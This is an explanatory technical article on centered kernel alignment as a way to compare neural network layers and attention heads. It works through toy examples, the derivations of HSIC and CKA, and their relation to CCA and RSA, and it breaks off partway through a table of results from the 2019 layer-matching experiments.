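# Centered kernel alignment: comparing neural network layers and attention heads

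## Activations, attention heads and the difficulty of comparing them

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two parts of neural networks arrange the same set of examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to the study of neural networks to compare layers within one network and across networks trained separately. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to attention heads, the parallel units inside the transformer networks that underlie today's language models.

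Some people make such comparisons to understand what networks learn, for instance whether two networks that start from different random weights end up with similar internal representations. Others want to find parts that duplicate one another, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did in *DHA* when they looked for similar attention heads that they could merge to save memory.

### A layer as a table of numbers

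A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. For any one input, a neuron outputs a single number, its activation. To study a layer, a researcher feeds n examples through the network and writes down what every neuron in that layer outputs for each of them. This gives the activation matrix X, with n rows and p columns: one row per example, one column per neuron. (Layers in image networks often output grids, which researchers flatten into a single row.)

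The table can also be read geometrically. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat a brain region as a space with one axis per neuron, where each object the animal sees is a point. A layer can be treated the same way, with each example as a point. The distances between examples are then what matters.

Here is a layer with two neurons and three images:

| Example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
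|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 2 |
| Dog | 4 | 3 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 averages 3 over the three images and neuron 2 averages 2. Centering subtracts each column's average from every value in that column, which leaves the cat at (2, 0), the dog at (1, 1) and the truck at (−3, −1). This moves the points so that their average is at zero, without changing the shape they form. The examples below use these centered values.

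Suppose a second network is a copy of this one with its two neurons swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. It computes the same function, but comparing neuron 1 in the first network with neuron 1 in the second will show a mismatch, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Reordering the columns would fix this case, but it would not help if the second network spread the same information over its neurons in different mixtures, so that no single neuron in one network had a counterpart in the other.

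### Rotating, scaling and stretching

An orthogonal transformation multiplies the activation matrix by a square matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Rotations and reflections are orthogonal transformations, and so are permutations, which only reorder the neurons. If we rotate the toy layer by a quarter circle, the new neuron 1 is minus the old neuron 2, and the new neuron 2 is the old neuron 1. The cat moves to (0, 2), the dog to (−1, 1) and the truck to (1, −3). All distances and angles stay the same, including the distance of 1.41 from cat to dog. Yet the old and new versions of neuron 1 have a correlation of about −0.76 across the three images, which looks like strong disagreement.

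Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Doubling the toy layer's activations moves the cat to (4, 0), the dog to (2, 2) and the truck to (−6, −2). All distances double and all angles stay the same.

An invertible linear transformation multiplies the activation matrix by any square matrix that another matrix can undo. Rotations and scalings qualify, but so do much rougher changes. Multiply neuron 2 by ten and leave neuron 1 alone, and the cat stays at (2, 0) while the dog goes to (1, 10) and the truck to (−3, −10). Before the stretch the cat was 1.4 from the dog and 5.1 from the truck. Afterwards it is 10.0 from the dog and 11.2 from the truck, so most of what made the cat and the dog a pair has gone. Dividing neuron 2 by ten brings it all back, which is what makes the change invertible. (Replacing both neurons by their sum would not be invertible, since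 nobody could recover the two original values.)

There is a respectable argument that a similarity score should disregard all of these changes. The next layer typically computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β is a constant offset and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Replacing X by XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W by A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) trace this argument to Raghu and colleagues in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures.

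Kornblith and colleagues rejected similarity scores that disregard invertible linear transformations, partly for the practical reason that these scores break down when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. For instance, if two neurons represent two examples as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), an invertible matrix can send them to any two points that do not lie on the same line through the origin, so the score is the same for all of those arrangements. The same problem arises with 1,000 examples and 1,000 neurons, and some image networks have layers with more neurons than their training sets have examples.

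The deeper reason is that the amount of variation along each direction carries information. In simple linear models, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. Kornblith and colleagues plotted how two networks of the same design but different starting weights represented images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that the directions of greatest variation were similar. A score unaffected by stretching would be the same whether two networks agreed only on their directions of greatest variation or only on those of least variation. Kornblith and colleagues therefore called for a score that stays the same under orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling but changes under other invertible transformations.

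That is a sensible compromise, though the case for disregarding rotations is weaker than the case for disregarding permutations. Reordering neurons, with the weights to match, never affects what a network computes. The same is not always true of rotation when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", meaning that its design encourages individual neurons to represent individual features. Rotation mixes those neurons together and loses this correspondence, which an interpretability researcher may care about. A score that disregards rotation will not detect the loss. Klabunde and colleagues make a similar point about word representations in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

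### Comparing examples first, networks second

One can avoid matching neurons across networks by recording how similar every pair of examples is within each network, then comparing the two tables of similarities. Both tables have the same rows and columns because both networks saw the same examples.

With the dot product as the measure of similarity (multiply matching coordinates and add them up), the table of similarities is the Gram matrix, XXᵀ. For the centered toy layer it is:

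| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Truck | −6 | −4 | 10 |

An entry is positive when two examples differ from the average in a similar direction, and negative when they differ in opposing directions. The table is n by n however many neurons the layer has, so layers of 64 and 4,096 neurons give tables of the same size.

Swapping or rotating the neurons leaves every entry of XXᵀ unchanged, because it multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, and (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Doubling all activations multiplies every entry by four, a factor that CKA's formula divides out. Stretching neuron 2 by ten does change the pattern, since the dog–truck entry goes from −4 to −103 while the cat–truck entry stays at −6.

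Centering matters because a large constant offset in the activations can hide the small differences a layer makes between images. Adding 100 to every activation in the original table changes the uncentered dot products to 21,426 for cat and dog, 20,802 for cat and truck, and 20,803 for dog and truck. Every pair then looks about equally similar, and any other network with a large constant offset would produce much the same table. Subtracting the column averages removes the offset and makes those differences visible again.

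Neuroscientists were using this approach well before CKA reached machine learning, because they faced a harder version of the matching problem. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) tested whether monkeys and humans represent objects alike. The data were electrode recordings from 674 single neurons in two monkeys, and brain scans of four people that measured blood oxygen in 316 small cubes of tissue per person. Nobody can pair up neurons between two brains with different numbers of neurons, let alone pair a neuron with a cube of tissue. But all the subjects had seen the same 92 images, so the researchers made a table for each species of how different the responses to each pair of images were. Over all 4,186 pairs, the correlation between the two tables was 0.49.

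Their breakdown of that figure shows that the agreement was uneven. The correlation was 0.66 among pairs of images of humans and 0.20 among pairs of inanimate objects, and they found no significant correlation among human faces, of which there were only 12. Much of the overall agreement came from coarse divisions that both species share, such as living things against objects. Like any score of this type, CKA reduces a whole table to one number and can hide the same unevenness.

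### Inside an attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Elhage and colleagues call these lists the residual stream. A token's list starts as a fixed code for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial code and everything earlier layers have added. The length of each list is called d_model, and would be 768 in a typical small model from their study.

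Attention layers are where information moves from one token to another. Each contains several heads that work side by side, an arrangement that dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. A head works in a much smaller space than the stream, of size d_k, often 64 or 128. Four weight matrices define it:

| Matrix | Shape | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Query, W_Q | d_model × d_k | turns the receiving token's list into a query |
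| Key, W_K | d_model × d_k | turns each token's list into a key, for matching against queries |
| Value, W_V | d_model × d_k | extracts from each token the content to pass on |
| Output, W_O | d_k × d_model | converts that content back to the length of the stream |

The head takes the dot product of the receiving token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, and divides by √d_k. A function named softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the tokens' values with those weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the receiving token's place in the stream. If X now holds the stream, with one row per token, the whole computation is

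head(X) = softmax(X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d_k) X W_V W_O.

Chen and colleagues write the output matrices of all heads as one large matrix, and Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own block and adding up the results. A head's queries and keys together determine which tokens it attends to, while its values and outputs determine what information it carries over from them.

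### Comparing outputs and comparing weights

One way to compare two heads is to run the same texts through the model and collect each head's outputs. Each token is an example, and these outputs form an activation matrix for each head, so everything above applies. The result depends on the texts, because two heads may behave alike on news articles but differently on code.

The other way is to compare the weight matrices, which requires no text. Chen and colleagues computed CKA between the key matrices of heads in the same layer, and between their value matrices. We can use a weight matrix in place of an activation matrix because both are tables of numbers, but in the shapes given above, its rows are coordinates of the residual stream rather than examples.

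Comparing weights also brings back the matching problem in a worse form. Li and Shen (2026) explain why in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For any invertible d_k × d_k matrix M, W_Q can be replaced by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. M and its inverse cancel in the attention scores, so the head draws on the same tokens to the same degree. For example, multiplying the first column of W_K by ten and dividing the first column of W_Q by ten leaves the scores unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹W_O does not change the head's output. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves the converse for layers whose heads are all distinct: if two sets of weights always give the same attention output, they differ only by changes of this kind and by the order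 of the heads. Some designs leave less freedom. For example, rotary position encoding, which builds each token's position into its queries and keys, restricts which matrices M work for W_Q and W_K.

CKA is sensitive to invertible linear changes like these, so two heads that do the same thing can score below 1 on their key matrices. Comparing outputs avoids this only if the researcher measures them after W_O, because the shorter vectors that the head computes before that step also change with M. Researchers can also compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, in which M cancels. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats these two products as the proper description of a head, and Li and Shen use them to pair up heads from two different models. They also have to correct for a rotation of the entire residual stream, because each model can have its own coordinates for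 it. Heads within one model don't need this correction because they share the same coordinates.

A high score on one weight matrix is ambiguous too. Two heads with identical key matrices will attend to different tokens if their query matrices differ, and heads with identical value matrices can add different information to the residual stream if their output matrices differ.

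## How centered kernel alignment is calculated

CKA condenses two Gram matrices, one from each layer, into a single number. Let X be the toy layer that places the cat at (2, 0), the dog at (1, 1) and the truck at (−3, −1). For Y, take a layer with a single neuron that outputs 1 for the cat, 1 for the dog and −2 for the truck. This layer separates animals from vehicles and does nothing else. Its Gram matrix is:

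| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Truck | −2 | −2 | 4 |

We measure how well the two tables agree by multiplying each entry of XXᵀ by the matching entry of YYᵀ and adding up the nine products. Cat with cat gives 4 × 1 = 4, cat with truck gives −6 × −2 = 12, and so on, for a total of 90. The total is large when the large positive entries are in the same places in both tables, and so are the large negative ones.

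### Comparing examples and comparing neurons

We can also calculate the 90 from dot products between neurons. Neuron 1 of X outputs 2, 1 and −3 for the three images, and its dot product with the neuron of Y is 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. Neuron 2 outputs 0, 1 and −1, which gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The squares of 9 and 3 add up to 81 + 9 = 90.

The two routes always agree, and Kornblith and colleagues build CKA on the identity behind this:

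tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a square matrix. For two symmetric matrices such as XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the trace of their product equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY). Since YᵀXXᵀY is YᵀX times its own transpose, its trace is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which is ‖YᵀX‖_F².

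The left side compares examples and the right side compares neurons. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one neuron in Y with one neuron in X. The sum runs over every such pair, so nobody has to match each neuron in one network to a neuron in the other.

### Centering and HSIC

The sum is useful only if both layers have centered columns. Multiplying X on the left by H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones, subtracts each column's mean. For a Gram matrix K, the product HKH subtracts from every entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. One can therefore center a matrix of similarities without the activations that produced it.

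With K as the Gram matrix of one layer and L as that of the other, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

When K and L contain plain dot products, this is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y. In the toy example it equals 90 / 4 = 22.5.

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced HSIC for a different purpose, as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Their definition replaces the table of covariances with an operator that can also capture nonlinear relationships, and the Hilbert-Schmidt norm is the Frobenius norm's counterpart for such operators. Plain dot products capture only linear relationships. If one neuron outputs −1, 0 and 1 for three images and another outputs the squares of those numbers, the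 first neuron fully determines the second, yet their covariance is zero and so is the linear HSIC. For certain richer ways of measuring similarity, an HSIC of zero does imply independence, provided it is the true value rather than an estimate from a sample. (The formula above is such an estimate, and it runs too high when examples are few, for which there are corrected versions.)

### Dividing by the size of each table

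HSIC depends on the scale of the activations: doubling every activation in X multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the HSIC of each layer with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. With dot products and centered columns, the identity above turns this into linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

For the toy layer, ‖XᵀX‖_F is √232, or about 15.23. For the animal–vehicle layer, ‖YᵀY‖_F is 6, so the CKA score is 90 / (15.23 × 6) = 0.98. If Y is instead a layer whose only neuron outputs 1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and 0 for the truck, the score falls to 2 / (15.23 × 2) = 0.07. The score is low because the toy layer distinguishes the cat from the dog much less than it distinguishes either from the truck.

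CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, with each matrix written out as a list of n² numbers. It therefore can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. It can't be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares. A score of 0 means that no neuron in X has any linear correlation with any neuron in Y.

Linear CKA therefore has the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues called for, and adding a constant to any neuron's activations also leaves the score unchanged. Stretching the activations by different amounts in different directions generally changes the score. For example, if we multiply the toy layer's second neuron by ten and compare the result with the original layer, the score is 0.70.

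The formula with YᵀX often takes much less computation than the one with Gram matrices. Comparing two 64-neuron layers on 10,000 images requires three 64-by-64 matrices, whereas each Gram matrix would have 100 million entries.

### Earlier versions of the formula

The formula is older than its use on neural networks. Many learning methods of the 1990s and 2000s used a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples and behaves like a dot product, possibly in a larger space. To work well, these methods needed a kernel that suited the task. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed taking the cosine, without centering, between a kernel's Gram matrix and an ideal one, which has 1 wherever two examples belong to the same class and −1 wherever they don't.

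Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the centering, which gave the formula that Kornblith and colleagues adopted. They justify the change with a small example. A fraction α of the examples lies at (−1, 0) and belongs to one class, and the rest lies at (1, 0) and belongs to the other. The kernel is the dot product plus 1. It separates the classes perfectly, so its alignment with the ideal matrix should be 1. Without centering, the alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is only 0.71 when the classes are equally large and rises towards 1 as their sizes become more unequal. With centering, it is 1 for any mixture of the two classes.

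Cortes and colleagues also measured how well alignment correlates with a kernel's accuracy on five data sets. For centered alignment, the correlation ranged from 0.94 to almost 1. For uncentered alignment, it was at least 0.86 on four of the data sets but −0.45 on the fifth, where centered alignment had a correlation of 0.95. Leaving out the centering therefore often does little harm, but it can make the score useless with no obvious sign that this has happened.

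Statisticians described linear CKA decades earlier under other names. Kornblith and colleagues note that it equals a congruence coefficient that Tucker published in 1951 and the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976 as a way to relate two tables of measurements on the same subjects. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses "RV coefficient" as another name for linear CKA.

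### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

Nothing in the definition of CKA requires dot products. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends on the distance between two examples:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The RBF kernel equals 1 when two examples have identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, trying 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. This keeps the score the same when all activations double, which would not happen with a fixed σ. Rotating the activations doesn't change the score either, because rotation preserves distances.

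In the toy layer, the distances are 1.41 between cat and dog, 4.47 between dog and truck, and 5.10 between cat and truck. With σ at 0.4 times the median distance, the kernel gives 0.73 for cat and dog, 0.04 for dog and truck, and 0.02 for cat and truck. Both pairs that include the truck get values near zero, despite their different distances. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth therefore mostly compares which examples are close neighbors, whereas linear CKA gives the most weight to the largest distances.

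*Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) restates a theorem that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/σ². This happens because exp(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small, so at large σ every entry of the Gram matrix is nearly 1 minus a small multiple of the squared distance. Centering removes the 1, and centered squared distances contain the same information as centered dot products, as proved in the last part of this section. Alvarez measures how large σ has to be with the ratio of the largest distance between examples to the median distance. A layer that places a few examples very far from the rest therefore needs a larger σ before the two scores agree.

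Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear version by default. The linear version is also easier to use because it doesn't require choosing a bandwidth.

### Canonical correlation and its variants

Before CKA, the usual tool for comparing layers was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that have the highest possible correlation across the examples. It then finds more pairs in the same way, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, until there are p₁ pairs, where p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / p₁, where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair.

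The weights can take any values, so scaling a neuron doesn't change the CCA score. If a neuron's output becomes ten times as large, a weight one tenth as large compensates. Because the weights are unrestricted, CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, and its score doesn't depend on how much a layer varies along each direction. In the toy layer, adding half of neuron 1 to half of neuron 2 gives exactly 1, 1 and −2, the output of the animal–vehicle layer. Half of neuron 1 minus one and a half times neuron 2 gives 1, −1 and 0, the output of the layer that separates the cat from the dog. CCA therefore gives a perfect score of 1 in both cases, whereas CKA gave 0.98 and 0.07.

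SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) was an earlier attempt to fix this weakness while still using CCA. It first reduces each layer to its principal components, the directions of greatest variation. It keeps enough of them to account for a set share of the variance, such as 99%, and runs CCA on those. Discarding the directions with the least variance removes much of the noise, but the remaining directions still count equally. Raghu and colleagues describe the method as invariant to affine transformations (invertible linear ones plus constant shifts). Kornblith and colleagues point out that this holds only if the transformation leaves the retained directions the same. Stretching the data strongly enough can change which directions are retained.

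Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the plain average of the correlations with one that weights each correlation by how much of the activity in X its direction accounts for. Kornblith and colleagues prove that PWCCA is closely related to ordinary linear regression. Squaring both the correlations and the dot products that make up the weights gives exactly R², the share of the variance in X that the best linear prediction from Y explains. Both PWCCA and regression are asymmetric, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

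### Too many neurons for the examples

Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues explains why CCA gave a perfect score twice. It proves that a score invariant to invertible linear transformations can't tell layers apart when the rows of each layer's activation matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Let X and Y be two such matrices, each with n rows and p columns, which requires p to be at least n. If a score s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A and every activation matrix Z, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

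To prove this, we find an invertible matrix A that turns X into Y. X has n independent rows in a space of p dimensions. If p is larger than n, we add p − n rows that are perpendicular to the existing ones and independent of one another. The result is a square matrix X′ with p independent rows, so it is invertible. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way. We then define A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because both of its factors are. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Since s stays the same when A multiplies its first argument, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

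Z can be any layer, including Y itself. X and Y then get the same score as Y and an exact copy of Y, even if X and Y are unrelated or one of them holds random numbers.

After centering, n − 1 neurons are enough to cause the problem, because the rows of a centered matrix add up to zero and so at most n − 1 of them can be independent. The toy layer has three images and two neurons, so it meets this condition. An invertible matrix can move its triangle of points onto any other triangle centered on zero, such as one with the cat at (4, 0), the dog at (−2, 1) and the truck at (−2, −1). This puts the dog close to the truck and far from the cat. Both canonical correlations between the original and transformed layers equal 1, but CKA is 0.45.

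The theorem does not apply to a score that is invariant only to rotation and overall scaling, because rotating or scaling a triangle can't change its shape. CKA therefore still depends on how the layer arranges the examples, although this does not make it reliable when there are very few of them.

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is even more invariant, and this makes it less useful for comparing layers. It stays the same under any invertible transformation, linear or not. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers is therefore the same, whatever the layers do. Kornblith and colleagues reject the measure for this reason.

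### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

CKA and CCA differ only in the weight they give to each direction. Principal component analysis describes a centered layer as a list of perpendicular directions. Each of the n examples has a position along each direction, and scaling the list of n positions to length 1 gives an eigenvector of XXᵀ for layer X, or of YYᵀ for layer Y. These eigenvectors are written uᵢ for X and vⱼ for Y, and their eigenvalues, λᵢ and μⱼ, are proportional to the layer's variance along each direction. The dot product of uᵢ and vⱼ is the correlation between the examples' positions along the two directions.

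If neither layer has redundant neurons, the mean squared canonical correlation is

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p₁,

and Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the squared correlations between all pairs of directions, one from X and one from Y. CCA counts every pair equally, whereas CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variances of X and Y along their respective directions.

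An example with four inputs makes the difference visible. Let a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1), three patterns over the inputs that have no correlation with one another. Let X = [2a, b], a layer whose first neuron outputs twice the pattern a and whose second outputs b. Compare it with [2a, c], which has the same large direction, and with [2c, b], which has the same small one. The four inputs land on these points:

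| Input | X = [2a, b] | [2a, c] | [2c, b] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |

In each layer the points form the same rectangle, four units long and two wide, but the inputs occupy different corners. In X, inputs 1 and 2 are at one end and inputs 3 and 4 are at the other. The layer [2a, c] has the same pairs, but with 3 and 4 swapped. In the layer [2c, b], inputs 1 and 4 are at one end and inputs 2 and 3 are at the other.

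All three layers have eigenvalues 16 and 4, so the denominator of CKA is 16² + 4² = 272 in both comparisons. X and [2a, c] share the large direction, which contributes 16 × 16 = 256, and none of the other pairs of directions correlate. The score is 256 / 272 = 0.94. X and [2c, b] share only the small direction, which contributes 4 × 4 = 16, for a score of 16 / 272 = 0.06. CCA finds one perfect correlation and one of zero each time, so its mean squared correlation is 0.5 in both comparisons. The scores that weight only by the variance in X fall in between:

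| Score | Same large direction | Same small direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Linear regression, R² | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | 0.06 |

SVCCA's scores here depend on its variance threshold. The large direction accounts for 80% of each layer's variance. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps both directions and scores 0.5, as CCA does. With a threshold of 80%, it keeps only the large direction, and the scores become 1 and 0.

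CKA ranks the two comparisons sensibly for someone who cares about which inputs a layer groups together, but it weights high-variance directions heavily. The large direction in this example has twice the spread of the small one, so it has four times the variance. Because CKA multiplies the variances of the two layers, the large direction counts sixteen times as much. With ten times the spread, it would count ten thousand times as much, and two layers that shared it would score 0.9999 even if they differed completely in every other direction. A CKA close to 1 may therefore mean only that two layers share one or two dominant directions.

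Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether a different weighting would suit some purposes better. They also describe a family of scores that connects these options, based on canonical ridge analysis, a version of CCA that penalizes large weights. With suitable normalization, the score equals CCA when the penalty is zero. It approaches linear CKA as the penalties on both layers grow, and linear regression as the penalty on only one layer grows. They advise against using the intermediate scores for exploration, because someone would have to choose the penalties, and the meaning of "similar" would depend on that choice.

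### CKA and representational similarity analysis

The neuroscientists who compared monkeys with humans used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which usually starts from a table of distances between pairs of examples rather than similarities. CKA and RSA were developed in separate fields and typically give different numbers. In *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, Williams (2025) shows that the difference between distances and similarities is superficial, because RSA gives exactly the same result as linear CKA if it uses squared distances, centers both tables and compares them by their cosine.

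Williams leaves out the algebra for lack of space, but it is short. Let D be the table of squared distances between the examples in one layer, and K its Gram matrix. Expanding the square gives

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Subtracting row means removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and subtracting column means removes Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j. This leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears in both layers' tables, so it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine by 4 and cancels.

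This holds in the toy layer. The squared distance between cat and dog is 2. In D, the cat's row has a mean of 9.33, the dog's column has a mean of 7.33, and the whole table has a mean of 10.67. Centering gives 2 − 9.33 − 7.33 + 10.67 = −4, which is −2 times the cat–dog entry of the Gram matrix. Alvarez writes out the same cancellation for any number of examples. Williams acknowledges that mathematicians working on other problems had published essentially identical results by 2013.

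The proposition also covers nonlinear kernels. For the RBF kernel, the corresponding distance is 2 − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ), which rises with the ordinary distance at first and then levels off. Williams notes that this closely resembles topological RSA, which Lin and Kriegeskorte introduced in 2024. Topological RSA flattens large distances to emphasize which examples are neighbors.

The remaining difference is the centering, which can matter a good deal. The layer that separates animals from vehicles and the layer that separates the cat from the dog have nothing in common, and their CKA is 0. Yet the cosine between their uncentered tables of squared distances is 1/3, because squared distances are never negative and any two such tables overlap to some extent. Williams gives a similar example and states that no arrangement of three points in a plane can score below 1/3 without centering. Williams leaves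 open whether RSA should always include centering, though a scale that starts at zero is easier to read.

Many RSA studies also depart from the proposition in other ways. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compares regions of the human brain with layers of artificial networks. It defines the distance between two examples as 1 minus the correlation of their activations, then correlates the two tables of distances. This distance is compatible with the equivalence because using it amounts to rescaling each example's activations before applying the usual formula. But correlating the tables subtracts one overall mean instead of a mean for every row and column, so the result is not a CKA score, and neither is the 0.49 between monkeys and humans. When the study repeated its main analyses with CKA, the results were consistent. This suggests that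 the findings don't depend much on the choice of distance and centering, but it is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

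## Matching layers across separately trained networks: the 2019 experiments

Before CKA, the evidence suggested that networks trained separately on the same task had little in common internally. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) searched for small groups of neurons in one network that matched small groups in another, and found almost none, even in layers close to the input or output. SVCCA had not revealed a clear correspondence between intermediate layers either. Kornblith and colleagues showed that how similar the networks appeared depended heavily on the measure, using an experiment whose correct result can reasonably be stated in advance.

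### Ten copies of a small image network

Kornblith and colleagues describe a "sanity check" for similarity scores that uses two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. The check scores a layer of the first network, such as the fourth, against every layer of the second. The second network's fourth layer should get the highest score because it has the same position in the same design.

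The 2019 experiments used ten copies of a small convolutional network, trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. The network has eight such layers, followed by one that averages each of 64 channels over the whole image and one that outputs the class scores. The copies averaged 89.4% accuracy. Each search was for the layer in one copy that matches a given layer in another. Leaving out the class scores, there were nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Ten copies with nine layers each, compared with nine other copies, make 810 searches.

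| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

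Linear CKA made about six mistakes in 810 searches. Most of the CCA family did no better than guessing, and the mean CCA correlation did far worse than guessing because it consistently scored the wrong layers higher than the right ones. The SVCCA results use the recommended 99% variance threshold. Kornblith and colleagues also tried thresholds down to 50%, but none revealed the order of the layers.

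Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the division that removes the effect of scale. A layer with very large activations can therefore come out as the best match in nearly every search, regardless of what it represents.

CCA probably failed in part because the layers differ so much in size. The first convolutional layer has 16 channels of 32 by 32 outputs, or 16,384 neurons, whereas the averaging layer has 64. Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training images for this comparison. Over that many images, 16,384 neurons with random outputs would, on average, account for about a third (16,384 / 50,000) of the variance of any pattern. CCA therefore favors wide layers regardless of what they have learned.

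### Transformers, where every score did reasonably well

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. They compared the 12 sublayers of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. These alternate between self-attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. With 12 sublayers to choose from, guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The examples were 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences.

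Each sublayer performs four operations in turn. It normalizes each token's activations, rescales each neuron by a learned factor, applies the attention or feed-forward computation, and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers recorded activations after each operation:

| Score | After normalizing | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
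| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
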